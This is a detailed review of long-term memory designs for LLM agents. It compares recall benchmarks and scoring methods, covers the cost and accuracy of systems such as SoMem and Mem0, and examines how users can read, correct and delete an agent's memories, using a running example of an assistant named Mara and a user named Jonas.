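Each statement in a Topic document has a footnote with the date of the event and the messages that support it. In simplified notation, the paragraph about Jonas's home might read:

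```
Jonas lived in Lisbon (e1). He moved to Oslo (e2) for a job
at the institute (link: work.md, paragraph 3).

e1: time 2026-03-03, source: session 4, message 2
e2: time 2026-06-14, source: session 31, message 7
```

Code then derives three views from the Topic documents:

G_t = Graph(T_t), L_t = Timeline(T_t), R_t = Recent_K(T_t)

The graph treats each paragraph as a node and each link as an edge, and lists the paragraphs that link to each one. The timeline puts each statement in a file for its date, so Jonas's move appears in timeline/2026/06/14.md. The recent view contains the K newest paragraphs, which the harness loads along with Core. Code rebuilds all three views from the text files after every accepted edit. If Mara corrects the date of the move in the Topic document, the timeline changes too, and she never has to maintain a separate graph.

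SoMem's graph records less than Graphiti's. A link has no label such as LIVES_IN, and the Lisbon statement has a date but no end date. Mara has to infer from the paragraph that Oslo replaced Lisbon. This is easy here because the two statements are side by side, but it would be harder if she had put them in different documents.

Before accepting an edit, code checks that the Source records are unchanged, that every citation and link points to something that exists, and that the dates are valid. If a check fails, the previous version stays in place. These checks don't test whether a statement is true, so Mara's mistake about Jonas's diet would pass if it cited a real message.

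Fu and colleagues report that SoMem beat the strongest competing method by two to three percentage points on each of three recall benchmarks. They also tested which parts of the design mattered by hiding one at a time from the model that answered 1,540 questions from LoCoMo:

| Hidden part | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | −8.64 | −11.67 to −6.11 |
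| Topic documents | −2.92 | −4.96 to −0.88 |
| Recent view | −1.30 | −2.98 to +0.30 |
| Timeline | −0.97 | −2.54 to +0.52 |
| Graph | −0.91 | −2.65 to +0.85 |
| Core | 0.00 | −1.16 to +1.09 |

The original conversations contributed most, which supports keeping them even when the summaries are good. The graph and timeline may have helped a little, but the intervals for their effects include zero. Each condition was run once, on a finished memory, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have organised its notes without one of these parts.

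The zero for Core is easy to misread because LoCoMo has no category of questions about preferences or standing instructions, which Core is meant to hold.

SoMem is expensive. Building the memory and answering all the LoCoMo questions cost $229.73, or $96.33 if the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated input. Mem0 cost $6.75. About half of the $229.73 went to building the memory, which other models can then use without rebuilding it.

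### When the files pile up

*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents*, published in July 2026, tested whether agents can keep a growing folder in order and whether that order helps. One agent filed incoming material, a second searched the folder to answer questions, and a third carried out tasks whose records became reusable instructions. The study used long conversations and tasks in simulated environments to compare agent-organised folders with unedited records and with retrieval of text chunks.

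Organising the files roughly halved the work of retrieval when there was a lot of material, but it didn't make any agent's answers more accurate. No single arrangement gave the best answers in every case. As the memory grew, every managing agent except the strongest became less disciplined about filing.

The choice of tools affected the folder as much as the choice of model did. If Mara's developers gave her different file commands, she might file her memories quite differently, even with the same model and persona. Large memories still helped every model in the study, and early memories kept their value, so deleting the oldest notes would be a poor way to fix a messy folder.

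Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Librarian Agents*, isolated the effect of folder structure more directly. They trained one model, the builder, to turn a collection of documents into summary files with links back to the originals. Another model then answered questions by browsing those files. Using 49 document collections and 435 questions, they compared the builder's original arrangement with a flattened version that had the same files but no hierarchy, and a shuffled version that kept the hierarchy but put files in the wrong places.

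| Arrangement | Correct answers | Accuracy (± standard error) | Tokens read while browsing (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 243 | 55.86% ± 2.58 | 3,635 ± 216 |
| Flattened | 251 | 57.70% ± 2.81 | 5,497 ± 356 |
| Shuffled | 225 | 51.72% ± 2.87 | 3,612 ± 221 |

Without the hierarchy, the answering model read about 51% more text, an increase far too large to be chance. It also gave eight more correct answers, but that difference is well within the margin of error. This is consistent with the July study's finding that organisation mainly saves work.

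The effect of shuffling is less certain. Accuracy fell by 4.14 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2.58² + 2.87²) ≈ 3.86

so the fall is only slightly larger than one standard error. All three arrangements used the same questions, which probably makes the comparison more precise than this, but Singh and colleagues don't give an interval for the difference. If the fall is real, a likely explanation is that the answering model trusted the folders. It read as much as before, but more of it was irrelevant. For Mara, a note about the funder's minimum in a folder called "travel" might be worse than the same note in no folder at all.

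The content of the files made a much bigger difference. On a closely related set of 443 questions, accuracy was 24% with files from the untrained builder and 64% with files from the trained one. The trained builder left an average of 42 summary files per collection, compared with about three for the untrained builder. The answering model also found some answers by following links to the original documents, such as an esports player's previous team, which the summaries had omitted.

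File names and folder depth also affect how much searching an agent does. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the same files in different layouts. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files were in one folder with descriptive names, and 7 to 16 when they were in a ten-level tree with random names. Singh and colleagues found that agents read more after flattening, but the hierarchy they flattened contained summaries that pointed to the files below, while a bare tree only adds folders to open. Mara would probably do best with a shallow folder, clear file names and a short index.

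The builder in *Librarian Agents* organised documents that never changed, but Mara's folder changes every time she talks to Jonas. A note filed in the right place can mislead her later. If Jonas applies to a second funder in November, the hundred-patient minimum will still be in the folder called "grant proposal", and she may hold his new draft to a rule that no longer applies.

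## Which designs recall best, and does recall change what the agent does?

Researchers usually compare memory designs by giving each system a long conversation and asking questions about it. LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM are common benchmarks of this kind.

### What the benchmarks ask

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of ten conversations, each between two invented people who chat about their lives. *AMA* (2026) gives the average length as about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens. Most comparisons use 1,540 questions. Of these, 841 need a single fact, 282 combine facts from several sessions, 321 concern time, and 96 also need general knowledge.

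The full LoCoMo set has 1,986 questions, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). Researchers usually leave out 446 of them, which *RecMem* (2026) describes as attempts to trick the model with false premises. One such question might ask Mara when Jonas moved to Stockholm. The usual LoCoMo score wouldn't show whether she would invent a date, which would be a serious fault in an agent who is supposed to speak up when evidence is weak.

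*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The questions test whether a system can find details from either speaker, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, track facts that change, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. In the common version, LongMemEval-S, the history for each question is roughly seven times as long as a LoCoMo conversation.

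BEAM, which has the longest conversations of the three, comes from *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025). Its smaller version, BEAM-100K, has 400 questions about 20 conversations and covers ten abilities. Two of these abilities, following earlier instructions and the user's preferences, are closer to behaviour than the rest because the agent has to apply what it remembers.

### How answers get their scores

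Maharana and colleagues scored answers with F1, a measure of word overlap. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "Oslo" and Mara replies "Jonas now lives in Oslo". Her precision is 1/5 and her recall is 1, so her correct answer gets an F1 score of 0.33.

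Most recent studies use another model to judge whether the answer is right. The LoCoMo prompt that Fu and colleagues used instructs the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. Taken literally, that would make a wrong city, such as "Lisbon", an acceptable answer to the question of where Jonas lives. A sensible judge would probably reject it, but how strict the test is depends partly on which model is judging.

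For BEAM, the judge scores each checklist item 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the results, so a score of 54 doesn't mean that 54% of the answers were right.

### Eight methods with the same model

Fu and colleagues' November 2026 comparison is the most useful one here because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, answered the questions for every method. GPT-6 Luna also built all the memories, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. As a baseline, GPT-6 Luna also answered with the full history in its context and no memory system.

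MemoryOS moves memories between short-, medium- and long-term tiers. Nemori keeps experiences that its model failed to predict. LightMem condenses conversations in stages, and E-mem reconstructs evidence from selected past episodes.

| Method | LoCoMo (% correct) | LongMemEval-S (% correct) | BEAM-100K (checklist score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.22 | 65.80 | 50.92 |
| A-Mem | 60.06 | 62.80 | 50.51 |
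| Mem0 | 80.32 | 72.80 | 49.00 |
| MemoryOS | 56.23 | 53.00 | 47.96 |
| Nemori | 72.53 | 66.40 | 47.96 |
| LightMem | 77.99 | 74.50 | 43.54 |
| E-mem | 86.30 | 65.20 | 43.36 |
| SoMem | 88.96 | 76.50 | 54.02 |

On LoCoMo, the best method scores nearly 33 points higher than the worst, but only E-mem and SoMem beat reading the whole conversation. On BEAM-100K, the gap is less than 11 points, and only SoMem beats reading the whole conversation. E-mem drops from second place on LoCoMo to last on BEAM-100K, so a good result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of results on another.

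Fu and colleagues developed SoMem and also chose the settings for its competitors. On BEAM-100K, Mem0 and LightMem retrieved 20 memories per question, while SoMem could take up to 50 turns to search and read. SoMem won on LoCoMo, but its final call to the model averaged about 18,600 tokens, including instructions and earlier search results, which is more than the average LoCoMo conversation.

The overall scores also don't show differences between question types that matter for Mara. On LongMemEval-S, LightMem had the best score for questions about the user's preferences (86.67%) and by far the worst for questions about what the assistant had said (25.00%). With LightMem, Mara would probably remember that Jonas wants bluntness and forget that she objected to his trial in May. SoMem scored 99.11% on the questions about what the assistant had said. But it scored 23.75 on BEAM-100K's questions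 that have no answer in the conversation, lower than every method except E-mem.

### Why scores from different papers don't make a ranking

In August 2025, Letta reported a score of 74.0% on LoCoMo for an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini and searched the conversations as files. Letta compared this with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its best version, and argued that agents work better with familiar file tools than with specialised memory software. This was one vendor's reply to another, and Letta also disputed the score that Mem0 had published for MemGPT. Letta's software had computed embeddings for the files, and the agent had to begin with a search by meaning, so the result is better evidence for letting an agent search repeatedly than for doing without embeddings.

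Fu and colleagues' score of 80.32% for Mem0 is higher than Letta's 74.0%, but they used a much newer model. *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 90.6% with GPT-4o-mini, which is higher than SoMem's score with GPT-6 Luna. But *EnSIMem*'s comparison table includes figures copied from another paper, so even the scores within that table come from different experiments.

The disagreement is plainest where two studies test the same systems on the same benchmark. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, also used LongMemEval-S:

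| | Fu and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Questions | 500 | 100 |
| Full history | 65.8% | 84.0% |
| A-Mem | 62.8% | 84.0% |
| LightMem | 74.5% | 77.0% |
| MemoryOS | 53.0% | 80.0% |

LightMem is 12 points ahead of A-Mem in one study and 7 points behind it in the other. Chance explains only a little of this. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score of 84% is

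√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

which is small beside A-Mem's difference of 21 points between the studies. He and colleagues also let most systems retrieve more text than they do by default.

The choice of judge alone can change a method's score substantially. When Fu and colleagues tested SoMem on BEAM's one-million-token version, 69.29% of its answers passed with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 84.14% with GPT-6 Sol. That 14.85-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst methods on BEAM-100K.

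Some differences between systems remain even within a single study. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured the running costs of ten memory systems, giving each the same model and capping what it could retrieve. They still had to rewrite some systems' prompts and give Letta shorter pieces of text so that its context wouldn't overflow. They conclude that a perfectly like-for-like comparison isn't possible.

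### Which part of a design matters

Zhou and colleagues found no overall winner among the twelve systems they compared. Graph-based Zep had the highest judged accuracy on LongMemEval, at 48.0%. MemOS, which combines several kinds of storage, gave the most exact answers on LoCoMo. Two of the study's co-authors work for MemTensor and helped develop MemOS. On DB-Bench, where an agent carries out series of database operations and the order of its earlier steps matters, systems that kept a record of those steps did best.

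Their tests of single components are more informative because the rest of the system stayed the same. The LongMemEval column below gives the percentage of answers that contained the exact reference text.

| System and change | LoCoMo F1 | LongMemEval exact text |
|---|---|---|
| LightMem: summaries instead of the user's original messages | 38.9 → 15.6 | 26.0 → 11.7 |
| LightMem: lightly compressed messages instead of originals | 38.9 → 38.6 | 26.0 → 10.7 |
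| MemOS: detailed extraction instead of fast extraction | 40.8 → 5.0 | 20.7 → 22.3 |
| MemTree: a deeper tree of summaries | 30.7 → 31.2 | 23.0 → 23.3 |
| SimpleMem: planning the search first | 18.7 → 20.7 | 17.0 → 21.7 |

The information a system keeps mattered much more than how the system arranges it. A deeper hierarchy can't restore a detail that a summary has dropped, such as the funder's hundred-patient minimum. MemOS's fall to 5.0 is so steep that detailed extraction may have suited LoCoMo badly, so generalising from this result is risky.

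Recall also depended on how old the evidence was. On LoCoMo, plain embedding search had an F1 of 37.1 when the evidence was recent and 7.4 when it was many sessions old. A-Mem and MemTree found old evidence more reliably, which is a point in favour of links and hierarchies when Mara needs something Jonas said in the spring.

### When building a memory makes answers worse

He et al. tested whether dedicated memory systems are worth building by comparing eleven of them with plain retrieval from chunks of the original history. They used three models and three benchmarks, LongMemEval-S and the harder PersonaMem-v2 and MINT-Eval. The dedicated systems beat a two-round version of plain retrieval in nine of 99 comparisons.

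The memory systems, both simple and complicated, still did much better than no memory. Without any history, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly, while the worst memory system reached 63.0%.

He and colleagues call the questions that a system gets right and plain retrieval gets wrong its memory benefit. The reverse is its memory tax, and

net value = benefit − tax

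With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval-S, one round of plain retrieval scored 77.6%. SimpleMem, which merges similar statements as it saves them, scored 73.6% and had a tax of 12.0 points. Its benefit must therefore have been about 8.0 points:

73.6 − 77.6 = 8.0 − 12.0 = −4.0

So SimpleMem did help with some questions, but it lost more than it gained.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from evidence that a system discards or distorts. PlugMem, a graph-based system, preserved 79.6% of sampled facts without loss. But MemoryOS preserved 98.4% and still trailed two-round retrieval by 8 to 10 points on LongMemEval-S, so most of its losses probably came later. He et al. found facts that were split across several entries, mixed with unrelated material or reworded until they no longer resembled the question. Mara's objection in May might survive word for word in such a store and still be hard to find.

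A simple remedy is to search both the original history and the built memory, then rank the results together. This raised SimpleMem's score from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.4% of two-round retrieval, and cut its tax to 5.2 points. On PersonaMem-v2, a test about users' preferences, it raised MemoryOS's score from 48.2% to 53.0%, while two-round retrieval scored 48.7%.

The benchmarks favour plain retrieval. On some of them, matching rare keywords was enough to answer more than half the questions. Memory that distils general lessons may be more useful in other work. When He and colleagues gave agents records of past tasks, condensed strategies sometimes worked better than full records on web tasks, though several did worse on tasks with other tools. Those experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which may have learned poorly from long records.

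### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Some newer benchmarks measure how memory affects an agent's work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for example, scores agents on professional tasks and leaves the choice of what to keep in memory to each harness. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests separately whether an agent recalls a memory and whether it acts on it.

The study used chat histories for 50 invented users and tested 20 preferences for each, or 1,000 in all. "Preferences" here include allergies and emotional troubles as well as tastes. The Know test asks about the preference directly, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test makes a request that the preference should affect but doesn't mention, such as planning a spring picnic. The two tests ran in separate sessions so that neither could remind the agent of the answer to the other.

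GPT-5 judged both. For the Act test, it compared the agent's response with one from the same model without any memory, and passed the agent if its response took more account of the preference. From the two results, Feng and colleagues calculated a utilisation rate:

utilisation = preferences recalled and acted on / all preferences recalled

Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the full history, had the highest rate of the sixteen systems, about two thirds. GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the preferences that users had stated outright but acted on 37.7%. The dedicated memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini to answer. That model acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0.

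That is a much better result for a memory system than those in *Memory Tax*, perhaps because the tasks differ. Reducing a conversation to short facts can remove a detail needed to answer a later question. But a weak model can more easily act on a line such as "the user has a pollen allergy" than on a remark buried in 30,000 tokens of chat.

The gap also depended on the type of memory. These figures are for preferences that users had stated outright:

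| System | Health: recalled | Health: acted on | Neutral tastes: recalled | Neutral tastes: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 85.8% | 10.5% | 80.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep | 44.4% | 5.6% | 61.1% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 92.0% | 15.4% | 88.7% | 30.0% |
| Letta | 92.6% | 19.8% | 91.4% | 35.8% |
| Mem0 | 96.9% | 57.4% | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 98.8% | 87.7% | 99.6% | 77.8% |

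Feng and colleagues emphasise that agents were worst at acting on health information, where failures can do the most harm. This was true of the systems built on GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on health information more often than on neutral tastes. The weakness may therefore come more from older or smaller models than from memory in general.

Recall depended heavily on how the user expressed a preference. Mem0 recalled 97.7% of the preferences that users had stated outright, 52.3% of those they had implied through their behaviour and 30.9% of those they had mentioned in passing. If Jonas told Mara to be blunt, she would probably remember it, but she probably wouldn't if he only mentioned, while asking for help with an email, that he was tired of polite reviewers.

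Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. They repeated the Act test with the relevant conversation in the context and, if that failed, with the preference itself. The conversation alone was enough in 30.7% of cases, so the original search had missed it. In 53.0%, the model succeeded only when given the explicit preference. In the remaining 16.2%, it failed even then.

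When users had stated a preference outright, almost half the failures happened because the search missed it. The Know question helps the search by naming the memory's subject, but the Act request, like Jonas's question about the forty-patient trial, doesn't name it.

### What a recall score can't establish about character

Most of these tests concern facts about users, so they can't show whether Mara's manner has changed, and neither can MemGPT's deep memory retrieval test. Questions about what the assistant said earlier are more relevant to her character, but she could remember objecting to a trial in May and still not object to one in September.

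Character also has to hold over many occasions, while Feng and colleagues tested each preference in only one scenario. If Mara acted on a remembered rule two times in three, and each occasion were independent, her chance of following it on five drafts in a row would be

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13

Whatever makes her miss the rule once may make her miss it again, so real occasions aren't independent. She might follow the rule on every draft about trials and never on other drafts, and one scenario wouldn't reveal that pattern.

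The Act test is also limited as a test of character. An agent passes only if its response takes the preference into account more than the same model's response without memory does. If Mara's underlying model already objects to small trials, her objection might not count as a pass, because her memory made no difference. That is reasonable for a test of memory, but a test of character also has to count behaviour that comes from training. An agent with no long-term memory would fail nearly every question on LoCoMo but could still object to every weak trial Jonas showed it.

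## Can a person read an agent's memory, correct it and trust the correction?

An agent with excellent recall also recalls its mistakes. Suppose that on 10 April Jonas asked Mara for a vegetarian restaurant because a visiting colleague didn't eat meat. She wrongly recorded that Jonas was vegetarian and has booked him meatless dinners ever since. To correct this, Jonas has to find the entry, remove it, and know that nothing else in her memory will bring it back.

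### Four meanings of transparency

A memory can be called transparent if Jonas can read what is stored, see what the harness loaded for a particular reply, trace a statement to its source, or learn whether the statement influenced the reply. A system can offer one of these without the others. Jonas might read "vegetarian" in Mara's store without knowing whether she had that entry in context when she last booked a table. A log of the prompt would show whether she did, but not where the entry came from. Even if he traced it to April, he wouldn't know whether it influenced her choice, because she might have picked the restaurant for being close to his office.

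| Design | Reading the store | Seeing what was loaded | Tracing a statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stream | Yes, in plain English | Only with a separate log | Reflections cite their evidence |
| Paged context | Yes, both blocks and messages | Blocks are always loaded, and search results appear in the message queue | By searching old messages, or through Git in newer versions of Letta |
| Vector store | Yes for the text, but not the embeddings | Only with a log of search results | A chunk is its own source, but an extracted fact needs a saved link |
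| Knowledge graph | Yes, through a query tool | Only with a log of search results | Graphiti links facts to messages |
| Plain files | Yes, in any text editor | Partly, because some files always load but the harness may cut them | Git shows when a line appeared, and a note may name its source |

None of the five designs shows influence, which takes an experiment. Jonas's laboratory could give copies of Mara the same request, some with the entry and some without, and compare:

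effect = P(vegetarian booking | entry present) − P(vegetarian booking | entry absent)

If the agent chose a vegetarian restaurant in 18 of 20 runs with the memory entry and 4 of 20 without it, the entry's effect would be 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. That would be strong evidence that the entry matters in general, but it couldn't prove that the entry caused last Friday's booking.

Deleted information can also keep influencing an agent after its text is gone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides what remains after a deletion into content that is still readable, traces that still influence decisions, and material from which the agent can rebuild the deleted information. For example, after a note about Jonas's diet is deleted, an agent could keep sending him to the same places because it still has a list of "Jonas's usual restaurants" that doesn't mention his diet.

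Commercial assistants mostly let users read what is remembered. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users can view, edit and delete saved memories, but must manage chat history, files and connected apps separately. OpenAI's public documentation gives less detail about where derived memories came from.

### One correction in five designs

The repair should remove the false note Mara derived from Jonas's April message, along with whatever she built on it, and add a true statement, such as "Jonas eats meat, and the vegetarian dinner in April was for a colleague". The message itself should stay, because it is true. Without the added statement, a later summary of the April conversation could repeat the mistake.

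Suppose a developer deletes the false record "Jonas is vegetarian" from an agent's memory stream. Two entries based on it remain: a reflection that Jonas cares about animal welfare and a plan to book a vegetarian café on Friday. Reflections cite their evidence, so a short program can find every reflection that cites the deleted record, then every reflection that cites those. But the model generates the citations and can omit a record that influenced a reflection, in which case the program will miss that reflection. It will also miss the plan, which has no citations.

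Paged memory makes the first step easy. Mara replaces a phrase in her block about Jonas, and the next call to the model contains the right diet. Her old messages are still in recall storage, though, and a search for restaurants might return one that begins "Since you're vegetarian". She can easily search the log for such messages. The running summary is a greater risk, because the error can pass from one summary to the next after the original messages have left the context window. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows something similar with a model that received only the last five messages. The user had given their location in message 1, which had left the window by the time the model wrote message 8. Message 8 still contained information about the location, because it drew on message 4, which had drawn on message 1.

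A vector store may hold the error in several wordings, such as "Jonas avoids meat" and "Mara booked Jonas a table at a meat-free restaurant", so deleting one leaves the others. A similarity search should find the closest paraphrases, but someone has to read the results and decide which are wrong, since "Jonas's colleague is vegetarian" would rank highly too. The deleted text may also remain on disk. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that Mem0 2.2.1 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. That shouldn't affect Mara's bookings, but it matters if the deleted memory contains a secret.

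When Jonas says he eats meat, Graphiti treats this as contradicting the old fact and gives that fact an end date. This works well for a change of address, but here it creates a false history. If Jonas corrects Mara on 9 October, the graph will show that he was vegetarian from 10 April until then, and she may conclude that he recently changed his diet. A developer could instead set the end date equal to the start date, so that no date falls within the fact's period and the graph treats it as never having been true. The recording dates would still show that Mara believed it for six months, and the links would still lead to the original messages from April. The summary of Jonas needs a separate check, because a model wrote it from many facts.

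With plain files, Jonas can open USER.md and delete the line. Copies may remain in daily notes or a list of restaurants. Searching for "vegetarian" will find the copies that use that word but miss one that says "the usual lentil place". If Git tracks the folder, he can find the edit that added the line and see which other files Mara changed at the same time. Footnotes like SoMem's would take him to the April conversation. The deleted line stays in Git's history, which is useful for an audit but means that editing the file doesn't erase the information.

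In every design, a session that is already running may still contain the error after someone corrects the memory. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting a stored record from a running agent changed nothing, because the value survived in the agent's earlier answer, summary, plan and cache. The simplest remedy is to start a new session. The paper's method recomputes only the affected steps, using 133 tokens instead of the 1,235 needed for a full reset.

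### Can an agent check a memory against its source?

Jonas noticed the mistake himself, but a link to the April conversation might have let Mara notice it first. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such links help. Its system, WikiTrace, extracts up to three short lessons from each past task. Each lesson links to an account of why the agent succeeded or failed and to the complete record of what it did.

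The agent receives all the lessons at the start of a new task and can open the linked records as read-only files. Its instructions are to open them when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed task, and whenever an action fails. WikiTrace never changes or deletes a lesson, so the agent has to deal with any contradictions as it works.

Lee and colleagues used eight sets of tasks, covering simulated household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, everyday apps and customer service for a shop. They compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons but no links. They also measured regression, the rate at which an agent failed tasks it usually solved without memory.

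| | No memory | Lessons without links | Lessons with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Regression | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from running the agent again without memory, so it measures ordinary variation. Both kinds of memory had lower regression, so many of the remaining failures probably had nothing to do with memory. More direct evidence comes from a model that compared failed runs with successful ones and attributed 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons without links, and 13 with them. The agent with links was also told to check its lessons, so the improvement may come partly from that instruction. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task.

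These lessons were about how to do tasks, and a mistake about a person may be harder to catch. On the three text-based benchmarks, opening a source gave the agent a lead of 10.4 points over the agent without links after something had gone wrong, but only 3.7 points when nothing had. When Mara books a vegetarian restaurant, the booking succeeds, so she has no reason to reread the April conversation until Jonas complains.

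### Does deletion reach derived memories?

In several studies, researchers planted a secret in an agent's memory, deleted the message that contained it and tried to recover the secret. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, did this with 50 chat histories that a model had condensed into summaries of key facts. With Gemma 3 12B, they could recover the secret from the summary in 21% of cases, whether or not they deleted the original message. Rewriting the summary from messages without the secret, deleting the summary or blanking out the secret in it each reduced the recovery rate to zero.

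*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had received a secret code with matched agents that hadn't. After the researchers deleted the original record but kept the summary, one direct question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. The matched agents never produced it, so the models weren't guessing. Recovery was easy because the summary was a word-for-word copy of the records. But in another experiment, the code remained only as parts in separate records, with a public rule for combining them, and the models still rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases.

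To delete everything derived from a message, a system needs a record of what was derived from it. Ameur and colleagues compare two ways of keeping this record: linking each new memory to the three items in the model's context that it most resembles, or linking it to everything the model had in context when writing it. Their system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the items it is linked to, so destroying one key makes every linked descendant unreadable, including copies in backups.

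They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, then asked how many an attacker with all the files and current keys could recover in full or in part:

| Deletion method | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| Delete the message from the database | 70 |
| Destroy the key to that message alone | 67 |
| Linera, with links to the three most similar items | 13 |
| Linera, with links to everything in context | 0 |

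The last method is safe because it assumes that anything in context could have influenced the new memory. It also deletes a great deal of innocent material. If a memory draws on f messages and a user deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 has a 37% chance. The measured losses were close to what this rule predicts. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had worked from four messages at a time.

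Small windows therefore suit facts about users. They suit an agent's character less well, because a description of Mara's habits has to draw on many conversations, so it would be among the first memories lost. Linera can delete a derived memory without changing its source, which Jonas needs, and can rebuild lost memories from the remaining messages. In the ten conversations, deleting 1% of messages halved the accuracy of answers based on session summaries, and rebuilding restored it.

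Correcting a record also leaves behind items built on the old version. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) corrected source records in the memories of agents that use software tools. The agents could still retrieve 80.2% of the items built on those records with Mem0, 79.4% with A-MEM and 76.5% with Zep, though some of those items may still have been accurate. MemoRepair, the study's own system, withdraws every affected item first and returns only rebuilt versions that pass a check. This reduces the share to zero by design, but only if the system has a complete record of which items were built from which sources.

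Even a perfect record of which memories were derived from which can't identify everything that needs deleting, because independent memories may point to the same conclusion. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 secrets that could also be inferred by combining ordinary messages. After the message stating a secret and everything derived from it were deleted, models given the remaining evidence still worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be worked out. Searches for material to delete had found only about half of the relevant evidence.

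The agents seemed to have forgotten much more. After this clean-up, agents using a store of individual messages answered 8% to 11% of the questions when they searched for the evidence themselves, but 41% to 46% when the researchers gave them the evidence that remained. So Jonas can't confirm the correction by asking Mara whether he is vegetarian. She might say no because her search missed the old bookings, then find them when he asks for a restaurant. Zhang and colleagues planted the clues deliberately, so the study can't show how often real conversations leave such clues.

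### Asking the agent to forget

Most users will just tell the agent to forget something. In Ohrimenko's examples, ChatGPT mentioned a fact again immediately after the user asked it to forget. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and promised not to retain it, then mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its replies to those prompts can still contain the information.

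Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget information. To pass, a system had to forget the information, resist attempts to extract it, be able to learn similar facts later and keep unrelated memories. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none. This standard is strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated memory was enough to fail a request. But the systems also did badly on the basic test of forgetting. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 gave satisfactory answers to 8.5% of the questions that tested whether it had forgotten something.

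The usual reason was that the request never led to a deletion. A plain vector store saves "please forget that I'm vegetarian" as one more message about being vegetarian. LangMem did delete memories, and with GPT-5.6 Luna it passed 37.9% of the questions about forgetting. It also lost facts nobody had asked it to remove, such as the user's street address, and answered only 20.0% of questions about unrelated memories. Some of those answers were probably missing from the start, because LangMem answered only about half of the recall questions even in conversations without a request to forget.

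Jonas has a better chance, because he can supply a replacement. When a user replaced a fact, every system with the two stronger models in the study gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. The old value often reappeared under persistent questioning, which would be serious for a secret but matters less for a diet. Jonas would therefore do better to say "I eat meat, and the vegetarian dinner was for a colleague" than "forget that I'm vegetarian".

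A model can also help decide what to delete. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) compared thirteen configurations, including Yang's own system, on 385 difficult cases. Simple matching rules almost always failed when the same identifier appeared with different spacing or capitals. Excluding cases that required editing part of a sentence, adding a model at the moment of deletion raised the pass rate from about 70% to 93–94%. The gain was smaller, 12 to 18 percentage points, on 77 cases written by outsiders.

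### Forgetting on purpose

A memory system may also forget without being asked, to save space or reduce clutter. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to reach the model, from deletion, which changes what remains stored or recoverable. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent weakens links between memories that prove unhelpful, but no link can fall below a minimum strength. Weakening the links to "Jonas is vegetarian" might make the bookings rarer, but the agent could still retrieve the entry.

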